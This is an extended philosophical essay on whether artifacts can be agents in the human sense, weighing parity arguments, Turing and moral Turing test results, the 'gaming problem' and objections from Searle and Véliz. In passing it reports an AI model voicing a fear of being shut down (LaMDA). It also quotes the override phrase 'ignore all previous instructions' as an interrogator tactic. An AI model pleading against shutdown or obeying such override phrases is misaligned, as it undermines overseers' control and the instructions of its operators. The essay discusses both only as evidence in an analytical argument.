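# Whether artifacts can be agents in the same sense as humans: the pragmatic account

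## The question and what makes something an agent

An agent is something that acts, rather than something that things merely happen to or through. When a woman opens a window, the agent is the woman, not the window. Philosophers have long asked what makes a human an agent. A newer question is whether an artifact, which is anything people make for a purpose, including software, can be an agent in the same sense.

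A robot arm welds a car door, a chess program gives up a knight, and a tenant signs a lease. All three do something, but only the tenant is uncontroversially an agent. Everyday usage is little help because it is so broad. People say that oxygen rusts iron, and talk of cleaning agents and analgesic agents, as *Agents and their actions* points out. Many philosophers reserve genuine agency for things that act intentionally, and treat the rusting as an ersatz action by an ersatz agent. Robots and programs are harder to classify than either the oxygen or the tenant. Laypeople and researchers alike describe the more sophisticated robots as weighing choices and making decisions, and *Assessing Agency, Moral and Otherwise* raises the question of how literally they mean it.

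Scholars of technology also disagree about whether artifacts can be agents. In *Agency in Humans and in Artifacts*, Mitcham (2014) traces the discussion from Alvin Weinberg and Langdon Winner, for whom artifacts extend people's political agency, to Bruno Latour, who treated humans and artifacts as equals within a single network. Later critics such as Albert Borgmann drew on both views but returned to human ethical agency, which they described as interacting with artifacts that are only agent-like.

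### What separates an action from a movement

Most current work on action starts from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) proposed that a person acted intentionally if the question "Why did you do that?" applies, in the sense that calls for the person's reason. For example, if a man lying in bed stretches out his leg to push off a heavy blanket, he can answer that he was too hot. If he falls asleep a little later and the same leg jerks in a muscular spasm, the movement may look the same, but it isn't an action, because it has a cause but he had no reason for it.

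The question also does not apply when the person can truthfully answer "I did not know I was doing that". It still applies when the answer is "for no particular reason", so idle doodling counts as intentional. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls this approach strikingly social, because it starts from questions people ask one another and leaves mental states and causes aside. Anscombe saw a weakness in the approach. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" answers a "Why?" without giving a reason for acting, so the approach has to pick out the right sense of the question, and that is hard to do without already using the idea of acting for a reason. The same problem arises with machines. Anyone can ask why the heating came on and get a correct answer, but it is unclear whether the answer could ever give the thermostat's reason.

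Davidson gave a causal account of acting for a reason. The standard theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls it, adopts this causal approach and holds that behaviour is an intentional action when the agent's intentional states cause it in the right way. Intentional states are states about something, such as beliefs, desires and intentions. The theory shares Anscombe's starting point, that intentional action is the basic notion, but she would have rejected its causal account because she held that a motive is not a cause.

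Why insist on causes? Speaks (2004), in his lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, sets out the argument. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without that being the reason why she did it. Imagine a woman who wants light to read by and would also quite like to wake her lazy brother. She switches on the lamp. Both desires fit what she did, but perhaps only the wish to read moved her. Davidson saw no way of explaining that "because" except as a causal one. The resulting conditions for doing something intentionally are these:

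1. The agent has a favourable attitude (a desire, a sense of duty, a passing urge) towards actions with a certain feature.
2. The agent believes that this action has the feature.
3. The attitude and the belief together cause the agent to do it.

Davidson offered these only as necessary conditions, and his own example shows they are not sufficient. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand goes slack. His desire and belief caused the movement that would satisfy the desire, yet he did not let go intentionally. This is why the account includes the clause "in the right way", which philosophers have found very hard to spell out. One proposal, which Speaks reports, is that the agent's attitudes must keep guiding a simple bodily movement while it happens, which the climber's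 did not do, and that for more complicated deeds events must follow the agent's plan.

Suppose you turn on the light and, without knowing it, alert a burglar. For Anscombe and Davidson, this is one event with two descriptions, intentional as "turning on the light" and unintentional as "alerting the burglar". The theory counts an event as your action if it is intentional under at least one description, so an agent does not have to intend everything she does.

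The chess program's output has many true descriptions: it warms the processor, it moves a knight, it gives up material for an attack. On the standard theory, the program acts if, under one of these descriptions, it made the move because of something it wanted and something it believed. The scores that the program computes for each position are inner states that cause the move. Some artifacts also guide their movements, as a robot arm with position sensors does when it corrects its path all the way to the car door. People dispute whether any of these inner states counts as a belief or desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, artificial systems present no obvious difficulty for those who allow talk of beliefs wherever it predicts behaviour well, as Daniel Dennett does with his "intentional stance", but it is far from obvious that they qualify for realists, who require the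 right internal states with the right contents. Davidson himself thought that only humans had beliefs, because he held that having them takes linguistic competence. That requirement seemed a safer way to exclude machines in 1982 than it does now that programs converse fluently, though a defender can still deny that fluent output amounts to competence.

A simple kind of agency is not necessarily one a machine could have. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the encyclopedia describes, define a minimal agency that requires no mental states and that even bacteria have. The agent must be a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that regulates its exchanges with them and keeps itself going through metabolism. Present artifacts have no metabolism, so on this view they lack even the agency of a bacterium. This result depends heavily on requiring metabolism, and someone who doubts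 that requirement need not accept the conclusion.

### Agency, moral agency and responsibility

A dog that digs up a flowerbed is an agent because it does something, but few people would judge the digging by moral standards. A moral agent, such as an ordinary adult, is an agent whose acts can rightly be judged by those standards and who may be answerable for them. Moral responsibility is narrower still, because it applies to particular acts. A nurse is a moral agent throughout her shift, but she is not to blame for an overdose caused by a vial the manufacturer mislabeled if she had no way of knowing about the error.

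Arguments about machines often confuse whether a machine acts with whether it is responsible for what it does. Showing that a robot could never deserve blame does not show that it does nothing. *Wolf's Argument and the Problem of Original Agency* discusses a thought experiment in which the philosopher Susan Wolf imagines a programmed android. She concludes that only an "objective attitude" towards it fits the facts, meaning that we may manage or repair it but resentment and gratitude would be out of place. Her conclusion concerns freedom and responsibility, so a person could accept it in full and still hold that the android does things, such as fetching the post.

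In *How a non-conscious robot could be an agent*, Søvik (2022) divides the participants in the separate debate about moral agency into "standardists", who think that a moral agent must have particular inner states such as rationality, free will or consciousness, and "functionalists", who judge moral agency by behaviour and reactions. The pragmatic account is closer to the functionalist view, but it starts with the earlier question of whether the machine acts at all.

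### Three readings of "the same sense"

Whether an artificial heart pumps blood in the same sense as a living heart depends on which comparison is meant. It moves blood round the body, and by that criterion it does. Its inner workings are of another kind, because it contains no muscle. It may also adjust less well when the patient climbs stairs, in which case it does the same job to a lesser degree.

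The question "Can an artifact be an agent in the same sense as a human?" is ambiguous in the same way. On the *criteria* reading, the artifact must pass the same tests that decide whether a human is an agent. On the *inner-nature* reading, it must have the same kind of thing inside it that makes a human an agent, whether that is consciousness, human-like beliefs or a will. On the *degree* reading, it must have as much agency as a normal adult.

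The degree reading sets a high standard because human agency involves many capacities beyond the basic ability to act. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents in having desires about their own desires, like a smoker who wishes he did not want a cigarette. Michael Bratman added the policies by which people govern themselves over time. Alfred Mele thinks agency itself does not require such capacities. In the encyclopedia's account, he replies that the standard theory was meant only to explain what it is to act intentionally, not what distinguishes humans from other agents. Mele seems right, since a tired man acting on a whim he would disown tomorrow is still acting. If so, falling well short of an adult human does not by itself disqualify an artifact from being an agent.

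An artifact could therefore pass on one reading and fail on another. A robot that met every test by which we recognise a hospital porter as an agent, but did so through inner states quite unlike a porter's, would pass on criteria and fail on inner nature. A machine that copied the workings of an infant's brain would share our inner nature, if any artifact could, but its agency would fall far short of an adult's in degree. The pragmatic account defends the criteria reading. It can also be applied to degree, but it includes no claim about inner nature.

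### The pragmatic stance

Someone who takes the pragmatic stance decides whether something is an agent by the evidence, uses and practices that govern the word "agent", without first settling what minds are. They ask what people rely on when treating one another as agents, then look for it in the artifact. Linda Johansson put the question this way in "The Pragmatic Robotic Agent" (*Techné*, 2013).

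The stance owes its name and much of its method to American pragmatism. In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce proposed that our idea of a thing is nothing more than our idea of its conceivable practical effects. To call something hard, for example, is only to say that many other substances will not scratch it. William James used the principle to settle disputes. In his lecture *What Pragmatism Means* (1907), he describes a camping party arguing about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk also moves, always keeping the tree between them. The campers disagreed about whether the man goes round the squirrel. James thought that distinguishing two meanings of "going round" left nothing to argue about. The man does go round the squirrel if the phrase means being north of it, then east, south and west of it. He does not if it means being in front of it, then beside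 it, then behind it, because the squirrel always keeps its belly towards him.

James's general rule is to ask what practical difference it would make to anyone if one side of a dispute were true rather than the other. If there is none, "the alternatives mean practically the same thing, and all dispute is idle". Suppose two people disagree about whether a robot is really an agent. They might expect different behaviour from it, or one might reason with it or hold it to its word where the other would only reset it. If they agree on every such point, James would say that they no longer disagree about the robot.

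Some of the campers called the distinction a shuffling evasion and said they had meant plain English "round". People who favour the inner-nature reading make the same complaint about agency. The rule alone does not refute them, but it does require them to say what would be different if they were right.

John Dewey is less closely connected to the pragmatic stance on agency. According to James, Dewey and F. C. S. Schiller extended the approach from meaning to truth, holding that ideas become true insofar as they help us deal with the rest of our experience. The stance shares Dewey's habit of judging a concept by what it helps us do, but it does not need this theory of truth, which James himself presented as separable from the pragmatic method.

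The pragmatic account can adopt more or less of Peirce's view. Peirce thought it "senseless jargon" to say that something with all the sensible properties of wine was in reality blood. By the same reasoning, it would be senseless to say that a machine resembled an agent in every observable way but was not one. A more cautious pragmatist can accept that it makes sense to ask whether such a machine is really an agent, but proceed without waiting for an answer. Part of Peirce's view also makes the test stricter, because he identified a habit by how it might lead us to act in any circumstances that could possibly arise, however improbable. A single well-rehearsed demonstration of agent-like behavior is therefore rather weak evidence that a machine is an agent.

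The stance is meant to avoid three disputes. The first is whether the machine is conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be the machine. The second is whether the machine's states have intentionality, the property of being about something, in themselves or only because designers and users interpret them that way. The third is about free will, and James listed "fated or free" among the arguments that never end. Compatibilists hold that people can be free even if everything they do has been determined beforehand. Libertarians deny this, and Søvik notes that each side finds the other's idea of freedom defective.

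Consciousness is harder to set aside by James's rule. Whether a machine can suffer makes a practical difference, because it affects how people ought to treat the machine. So the pragmatist has to argue separately for a narrower claim, that the answer makes no difference to whether the machine *acts*.

### Four cases

Four artifacts serve as test cases from here on:

- A thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below a set temperature and off again when it is warm enough.
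- A chess program compares the positions that its possible moves would lead to and plays the move it scores highest.
- A care robot works in a home or a hospital, where it might fetch medicines, remind a patient to take them and help a frail person out of bed.
- A language-model agent is a large language model, a program trained on a great quantity of text to produce more of it, which its developers have connected to tools such as a web browser and run in a loop so that it can carry out tasks.

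## Judging machines by the evidence we use for people

When a hospital porter steers a trolley round a wet patch of floor, and says afterwards that he didn't want to slip, nobody asks for further proof that he is an agent. His colleagues have seen what he did and heard why he did it. The parity argument applies the same standard to machines:

1. We judge other humans to be agents from their behaviour and from the reasons they give for it.
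2. We never inspect their minds to check.
3. The same evidence should bring the same verdict, whether a human or a machine supplies it.
4. So a machine that supplies this evidence is an agent.

Premise 2 rules out the objection that the porter has passed a further test that the machine has not. Strictly, though, the premises show only that we should *judge* the machine to be an agent, and people can judge wrongly on good evidence. A cautious pragmatist can admit this and point out that we run the same risk when we judge the porter to be an agent.

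### Turing's reply about other minds

The argument goes back to Alan Turing, although he wrote about thinking rather than acting. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. In what people now call the Turing test, the interrogator has to tell a human from a machine.

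Turing considered an objection from Professor Jefferson, who said in a 1949 lecture that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing answered that, on the most extreme form of this view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, and the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. Each of us might then conclude that he thinks and his neighbour does not. Turing wrote that instead of arguing the point for ever, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks". He expected Jefferson to give up the objection rather than doubt that his neighbours think.

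The word "convention" doesn't suit the parity argument very well. If we credit other people with minds out of politeness, we are free to be polite to machines or not, and no evidence obliges us either way. The argument depends on the stronger claim that we infer that people are agents from what they do and say. But then the strength of the inference varies with everything else we know about them.

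Turing thought that a machine's answers could be evidence of understanding. He compared his game to the viva voce, a spoken examination used to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. He imagined questioning a machine that had written a sonnet comparing someone to a summer's day. When the examiner suggests "a winter's day" instead, the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day, and it defends this answer when he points out that Christmas is a winter's day. Turing did not think Jefferson would dismiss a machine that gave such good answers as an "easy contrivance", such as a recording that someone switches on at the right moments.

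Turing was less interested than the pragmatist in how people use words. He thought that relying on common usage to settle whether machines can think would reduce the question to an opinion poll, which he called absurd. He did predict that usage would change, so that by the end of the twentieth century one could speak of machines thinking without expecting anyone to object.

### The moral Turing test

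Sixty years later, Linda Johansson extended the argument to moral responsibility. *The Functional Morality of Robots* (Johansson 2010) proposes that we use the same criteria for robots as for humans. We look at how people behave and listen to the reasons they give for their judgments to determine whether they understood the situation properly. If a robot did as well under this scrutiny, it would pass a "moral Turing test", and Johansson thinks we should then hold it morally responsible for its actions. *Robots and Moral Agency* makes clear that she had future robots in mind. Her thesis, *Autonomous Systems in Society and War*, also includes the more basic claim that robots should count as agents if they can behave as if they are agents in such a test. The parity argument needs this more basic claim, and responsibility is a further step.

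Colin Allen and colleagues described a Moral Turing Test in which a judge questions a human and a machine about morality alone, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* that the judge could identify a machine because its answers were better than the human's. To avoid this, Allen and colleagues suggested a comparative version, in which the judge says which set of answers is more moral and the machine passes if its answers are at least as good.

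Suppose a care robot refuses to give a patient a second sleeping pill. Asked why, it says that the first may not have taken effect yet and that two together could slow his breathing. The judge then changes the case, asking what the robot would do if the patient had vomited up the first pill, or if he were begging for another. A robot with one stock answer would soon fail. A robot that passed would have shown that it can pick out what matters in a situation, and change its verdict when the facts change, about as well as people whom we already hold to account. It would not have shown that it understands its words rather than merely arranging them correctly, but Johansson replies that nobody can determine which of these anyone is doing, human or robot.

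Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that the test is not enough to evaluate the ethics of an autonomous system's behaviour. They prefer verification, in which engineers design the system to be transparent, with explicit representations of how it uses norms to make decisions, so that other people can check those decisions. An inspector of the care robot would look for the rule about the interval between doses and confirm that it controls the pill drawer. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures talk about morality, when morality is mainly a matter of what one does. A robot might explain very well why nobody should have a double dose and still give a patient one.

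Verification seems the better way to decide whether to let a robot near patients, but it does not show whether the robot is an agent. A thermostat with one clearly labelled rule is easier to verify than the porter, but that does not make it more of an agent. Thomas and Hussain's objection does bear on agency, because someone who only hears the robot talk has half of the evidence in premise 1. Watching the robot on the ward as well would supply the other half.

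More recently, Bohn (2024) defended the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, arguing that a machine that passes acts morally, but that one that fails may do so too. This meets a worry Turing had raised about his own game. A man pretending to be a computer would fail at once because he is slow at arithmetic, and it would be silly to conclude that he can't think. The exchange continued in the same journal with a paper by Diane Proudfoot and a 2025 reply from Bohn. However, passing is sufficient only if nothing could pass without acting morally, and experiments with language models give some reason to doubt that.

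### What happened when people ran the tests

Aharoni and colleagues believed they were the first to try the moral version of the Turing test on a large language model. They asked students on a philosophy course to explain why each of ten acts, from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral, was or was not wrong. They kept the best human answer for each act, then put the same question to OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 and took its first response. 299 US adults then compared the two answers side by side. The analysis covered the 286 who passed the attention checks.

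At first the participants did not know that a machine had written any of the answers, and only seven guessed it. Participants preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of the ten qualities surveyed, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness, and had no clear preference on compassion, emotion or bias. The preference was consistent but not large, with the median participant leaning 1.4 points towards the computer on a scale from 10 points in favour of the human to 10 in favour of the computer. The researchers then revealed that a chatbot had written one answer in each pair and asked which. 80% of participants were right more than half the time, and many mentioned word choice and length as clues. So GPT-4 passed the comparative version of the test but failed the version in which the judge must not be able to tell which answer is the machine's.

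Neither result is much evidence about whether GPT-4 is an agent. The participants read single paragraphs and could not ask follow-up questions, as Turing's examiner does, or change the case, as the judge of the care robot did. GPT-4 also took no action in response to a robbery or a funeral. The study does show that readers who don't know the source will accept a language model's moral explanations as good.

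Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, allowed real conversation. They recruited 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each interrogator chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then said which was the human. The researchers tested some models twice, once with a bare instruction to convince the interrogator and once with an added persona, that of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison they included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. Over 1,023 games, interrogators mistook each machine for the human at these rates:

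| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the machine from the human after five minutes of questioning. With GPT-4.5 prompted to adopt a persona, interrogators made the right identification 27% of the time, which is much worse than guessing.

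This is a striking result about imitation but poor evidence of agency. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's score, and it is hard to believe that a few lines about slang turned the model into an agent. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, a far less capable program. The interrogators' methods help to explain this. They made small talk in 61% of games, and the reasons they gave for their verdicts most often concerned linguistic style or the flow of the conversation, and much less often knowledge or reasoning. Jones and Bergen describe the test as fundamentally a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person without the other party noticing.

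A tougher examiner would get better evidence. Interrogators were most accurate when they said something strange to see how the witness would react, or told the witness to ignore all previous instructions. But they still had only typed words to judge by. Sparrow argues in *The Turing Triage Test* that we recognise persons partly through expressive faces and bodies, which a typed conversation leaves out. A defender of parity can accept this and ask for more evidence of the same kind we have about people. The problem with this reply is that we know things about people before they say or do anything.

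### When the same behaviour is weaker evidence

The porter's colleagues know that he was born, grew up and has a brain much like theirs. They know from their own experience that such creatures act for reasons. When he explains why he steered round the wet patch, his explanation adds to evidence that was already very strong. A machine that says the same words may lack this background, so the total evidence can differ even when the behaviour matches. Premise 3 is true if "the same evidence" means all the evidence, but then premises 1 and 2 don't describe all our evidence about people.

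Two of Johansson's examples count against treating biology as a *requirement* for agency: a human mind transferred into a computer, and aliens who are actually robots. In both cases, it would seem arbitrary to stop regarding the creature as an agent just because we had learnt what it was made of. The examples do not show that biology is worthless as evidence, and they have little bearing on language models. The transferred mind would keep the organisation of a human mind, and the aliens would presumably not have learnt their behaviour by copying ours. A language model lacks that organisation and learnt its behaviour from us.

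Language models raise a further problem because of how they learn. Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch named it the gaming problem in an essay on sentience, the capacity to feel, published in the magazine Aeon and also in YFile (2023). They begin with Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient after it told him it had a deep fear of being turned off. When a human says this, it is evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training data contained much information about which descriptions of feelings people find believable, and its designers had built it to produce what a human might say, so the same words from LaMDA should no longer persuade us.

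Gaming in this sense requires no intention to deceive, and it can involve physical behaviour as well as language. Andrews and Birch describe a robotic patient, built at Imperial College London for training doctors, that makes pained faces when someone presses on it. The robot detects the pressure and produces an expression modelled on a typical human response, so its grimace is not evidence of pain. Animals do not raise this problem, because they have not been trained on records of human behaviour. If an octopus tends its wounds and shows many other varied signs of pain, the best explanation is that it feels pain. Andrews and Birch would accept the same kind of evidence from a robot that ran a neuron-by-neuron copy of an animal's brain. Training on records of human behaviour weakens the evidence, but a silicon machine need not have had such training.

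The same thing happens with agency, perhaps more sharply, because people give reasons in words. Human writing contains many answers to Anscombe's question "Why did you do that?", so a system trained to continue that writing will produce good answers whether or not it has ever done anything for a reason.

How much this matters depends on which of two explanations is more likely. A system may show the marks because it has the property, or because it has learned how to persuade us. Birch compares these explanations for sentience in Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI*. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, gives a way to weigh them. In a purely illustrative example, 100 of 1,000 machines are agents, so the starting probability, or prior, is 10%. The marker is that a machine gives sensible reasons for what it did.

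Suppose first that 95% of the agents show the marker and only 5% of the others do. Then 95 agents and 45 non-agents show it, and a machine that shows it is an agent with probability

0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 95/140, or about 68%.

Now suppose that the machines have all learnt from human text, so that 90% of the non-agents show the marker as well. That makes 810 non-agents alongside the 95 agents, and the probability becomes

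0.10 × 0.95 / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.90) = 95/905, or about 10.5%.

The marker has raised the probability by half a percentage point. The two calculations differ only in how often a non-agent would produce the same behaviour. The absence of the marker would be more informative than its presence. In the second case, only 5 agents and 90 non-agents lack it, so a machine without it has about a 5% chance of being an agent. For the porter, we start at 99%, and the nearly useless marker leaves us at about 99%, so hearing his reasons adds almost nothing.

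A defender of parity can dispute the figure of 90%. Turing's machine sustained a searching conversation, and perhaps nothing could do that for long without states that work like beliefs and goals. This is a serious reply, but it needs support from how such systems work, since the quality of the conversation is what is in dispute. The defender can also say that children learn to give reasons by copying adults, so human reasons are gamed too. Children do copy the words. But long before a baby can say why, she reaches for a toy and tries again when someone moves it, so we have evidence of her agency that doesn't depend on her talk.

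### Evidence that imitation would not supply

The case of the baby suggests the best reply for defenders of the parity argument. We can still use behaviour as evidence if we look for behaviour that a non-agent trained on human text would be unlikely to produce. In the example, the aim is to bring the 90% back down towards 5%.

Sentience researchers have begun to test language models without relying on the models' reports about themselves. Scientific American describes one such study, modelled on an experiment in which scientists gave hermit crabs electric shocks and noted how strong a shock made them abandon their shells. The improvement may be limited, because a language model's choices are still text, and human writing is full of people weighing pain against gain. Andrews and Birch want to go further and look for features of the computation itself. In IEEE Spectrum's interview *Worry About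 Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, Birch said that he does not claim to have the solution.

Agency may be easier to test than sentience, because acting for a reason affects what happens. The care robot might skip a lunchtime dose and explain that the patient was asleep. A text-trained system could give that plausible explanation whatever had moved it to skip the dose. To check the explanation, testers can repeat the situation with the patient awake and everything else unchanged. If the robot still skips the dose, the patient's being asleep was not the reason. If it gives the dose, and its other explanations also hold up when testers vary the facts they mention, then its explanations match what moves it to act. This is an experimental test of Davidson's "because". A system that had only learnt to sound reasonable would often fail it, as would some people, who are not always right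 about their own motives.

Actions can also be harder to fake than words. A language-model agent trying to book a train ticket might find the railway's website down. It could try another seller, or stop on discovering that its user already has a ticket. A model can copy the sentence "I tried everything" from a novel, but it can't book a ticket by repeating those words. Tests should use obstacles that the developers are unlikely to have prepared the system for, since it can learn a routine for a familiar problem just as it learns a phrase. The tests would also need to be updated regularly. Andrews and Birch remark that their own essay would soon enter the training data of language models, and so will any published test.

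The gaming problem hardly arises for the chess program, because the program has no human explanations to copy. But the program also gives no reasons when asked, so it provides only part of the evidence in premise 1.

We can require experiments before believing a machine, but not before believing the porter, and still hold both to the same standard. Similarly, a bank clerk applies one standard when she asks a stranger for identity papers but not a customer she has known for years, because she already has the evidence about the customer.

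## Whether agency can be judged without settling consciousness and meaning

Testers can change one fact at a time to find out whether a care robot skipped a dose because the patient was asleep. Some philosophers would accept the result and still deny that the robot acted. One view is that the robot's internal state is about the sleeping patient only because people interpret it that way. Another is that a thing that feels nothing can't have a reason to do anything. If either view is right, we can't tell whether the robot is an agent without first settling a question about its mind, and the pragmatic stance fails.

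### Searle on borrowed meaning

A pencil mark on a door frame records a child's height because a parent put it there for that purpose. Its intentionality, or aboutness, is derived, because it comes from the people who make and interpret the mark. A thirsty woman's desire for water seems to have original intentionality, because it is about water whether or not anyone interprets it.

John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program can't give a computer more than the derived kind. He imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese symbols, which he cannot read, and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in strings of symbols. He matches their shapes against the rules and passes other symbols back, and the rules are so good that his answers read like a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese, though he has done everything that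 a computer does when it runs a program. Applied to agency, the argument runs:

1. A program handles symbols by their shape alone.
2. Handling symbols by shape alone does not give them meaning.
3. So a program's states mean something only to the people who write it or use it.
4. A goal of one's own is a state that is about some outcome without needing an interpreter.
5. So running a program never gives a machine goals of its own, and on the standard theory the machine does not act.

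Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, rulebook included, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he would still not understand Chinese. Another reply, which bears more directly on agency, is that putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms would connect its symbols to things as well as to one another. Searle answered that some of the symbols reaching the man might come from a camera, and some of those he hands back might move an arm, but he still wouldn't know what any of them meant.

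That is true of the man, but the reply was about the robot. The care robot has an internal state that normally arises when the patient is asleep and keeps the pill drawer shut. It would still do both if every manual were lost and nobody could read the code. Searle would call this mere causation, which even a thermostat has. So the dispute over premise 2 is about whether a state can get its meaning from its causes and effects, and no test of the robot's behaviour will settle that.

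*Interrogating artificial agency* (Wong, 2025) mentions a way round the argument. Some philosophers recognise primitive actions that need neither reasons nor a mind, and Tyler Burge attributes them even to certain single-celled organisms. A robot might act in this sense whatever its symbols mean. But this sense of action isn't enough for the pragmatist, because the porter who steers round a wet patch does more than a single-celled organism.

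### Are human goals derived too?

Daniel Dennett replied to Searle, in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), that human aboutness is derived as well. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until then. To keep the capsule safe and supplied with energy, you put it inside a giant robot that can move about, look for fuel, avoid danger and make deals with other robots. You will be asleep and unable to steer, so you build the robot to work out its own plans. Whatever it seeks, it seeks because you wanted to survive, and on Searle's view it doesn't really seek anything. Yet biologists such as Richard Dawkins describe human bodies as survival machines too, which natural selection has built for the benefit of genes. Dennett's argument is then:

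1. The robot's goals are derived, because you built it to serve an end of yours.
2. Our goals are derived in the same way, because natural selection built us to serve the copying of genes.
3. Our goals are nevertheless real enough to make us agents.
4. So the fact that a robot's goals are derived does not stop it from being an agent.

The main answer is that natural selection, or "Mother Nature", has no intentions, as Jerry Fodor insisted against Dennett. The pencil mark gets its meaning from a parent who means something by it. Selection may explain how people came to have goals, but people can't have derived their goals from it in the same way. Premise 2 is therefore false if "derived" has the same sense as in premise 1.

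This answer seems right, but it gives less reason to exclude machines than it appears to. If selection has no goals, then a process without goals produced creatures that have them, and it would be odd if being designed by engineers prevented a machine from having goals. Engineers also produce most of a language model's inner states indirectly, by running a training process that adjusts the model's numbers until its output improves. This is closer to selection than to making a pencil mark.

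Searle thought that human brains have something no program supplies, the biological powers to cause mental states. He also allowed that an artifact that duplicated those powers could think. His argument is that running a program is not enough to produce mental states, so even if it is sound, it doesn't show that no artifact can be an agent.

### Intentions and where they come from

*Machine Intentions* describes Lynne Rudder Baker's related argument that machines cannot be original agents, because an original agent must be able to form intentions, forming them takes an irreducible first-person perspective, and machines necessarily lack one. Baker took an intention to be a disposition to think, with endorsement, something like "I shall do A". The "I" matters because, for example, a care robot that receives the message "Robot 4 has a low battery" will drive to the charger only if it registers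 that *it* is Robot 4.

Programmers can give a robot that much. Baker could deny that it amounts to a first-person perspective, but she would then have to say what is missing. If the missing feature would change how the robot behaves, testers can look for it. If it is the felt sense of being someone, her objection is about consciousness.

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), focused more on where a machine's intentions come from. Simon (2020), drawing partly on Johnson, adds to the standard theory of action that a moral agent's behaviour must affect the world and help or harm someone. Johnson thought that computers fail to be moral agents before the question of their effects arises, because they have no mental states. Even if we chose to describe some of their states as mental, she argued, they would lack the intentions to act that arise from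 an agent's freedom. She still distinguished computers from morally neutral things like rocks, because designers and users build their purposes into them. In her view, when a nurse sends the robot for medicine, the designer, the robot and the nurse all contribute to one human action.

The porter also fetches medicine because a nurse sends him, and he learnt how from other people, but the errand is still something he does. Johnson can answer that the porter was free to refuse, and that a robot that follows its design is not. This is a serious answer, but it makes her case depend more on freedom than on meaning. Someone who accepts her account of the shared human action could still ask whether the robot's part in it is an action too.

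### Does acting require feeling?

*Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (Himma, 2009) argues that each condition of moral agency presupposes consciousness. Himma defines an agent as an intentional being that performs acts. A dog is an agent and a tree isn't, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent must also be able to choose its acts freely and to know right from wrong. That knowledge involves having concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic moral principles, recognizing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases.

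Consciousness is not listed among these conditions. Himma thinks accountability requires it, because it makes no sense to praise or censure a being that can't experience states like pride and shame, however sophisticated its computations. This is plausible for blame, but it doesn't apply to simple agency. We can conclude that a dog dug up a flowerbed without knowing whether dogs feel shame. To show that agency requires consciousness, Himma needs the further premise that only conscious beings can have intentional states.

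Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives an argument that comes closer to supplying it. Philosophers use the word "zombie" for an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves just like one but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and break promises as people do, with no empathy or guilt. Véliz regards algorithms as partial zombies, since they take over some of our decisions, such as whom to hire, but feel nothing. Her argument comes to this:

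1. A moral agent acts for moral reasons.
2. A consideration is a reason for someone only if it matters to her.
3. Nothing matters to a being that cannot feel.
4. Algorithms cannot feel.
5. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Suppose a robot offers to carry a woman's heavy shopping. Véliz says that the woman's struggle is only an instruction to the robot, not a reason to help. The robot has no desire to relieve her and no idea what aching arms are like. Véliz also thinks that no one could persuade it to stop helping by giving it good reasons, because people can only program it differently.

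Véliz presents this as an argument about moral agency, but premises 2 and 3 are not specifically about morality. If they are true, the care robot never acts for a reason. The fact that the patient is asleep, for example, cannot be its reason for skipping a dose. The pragmatist therefore has to answer these premises even if she makes no claim about morality.

An obvious reply is that a machine that responded to reasons exactly as people do would be a moral agent. Véliz doubts that any machine will. Programmers would have to give it stand-ins for moral reasons, such as "don't make people cry", and these fail in unforeseen cases, such as when a child needs a vaccination. She also fears that blaming machines would let the people who design and deploy them escape blame. Her first point is a prediction about engineering, and it is harder to rely on now that many systems learn from examples instead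 of rules written by programmers. Her second is a good reason to keep blaming designers, but it doesn't show that the machine didn't act, since an employer can be to blame for what an employee does.

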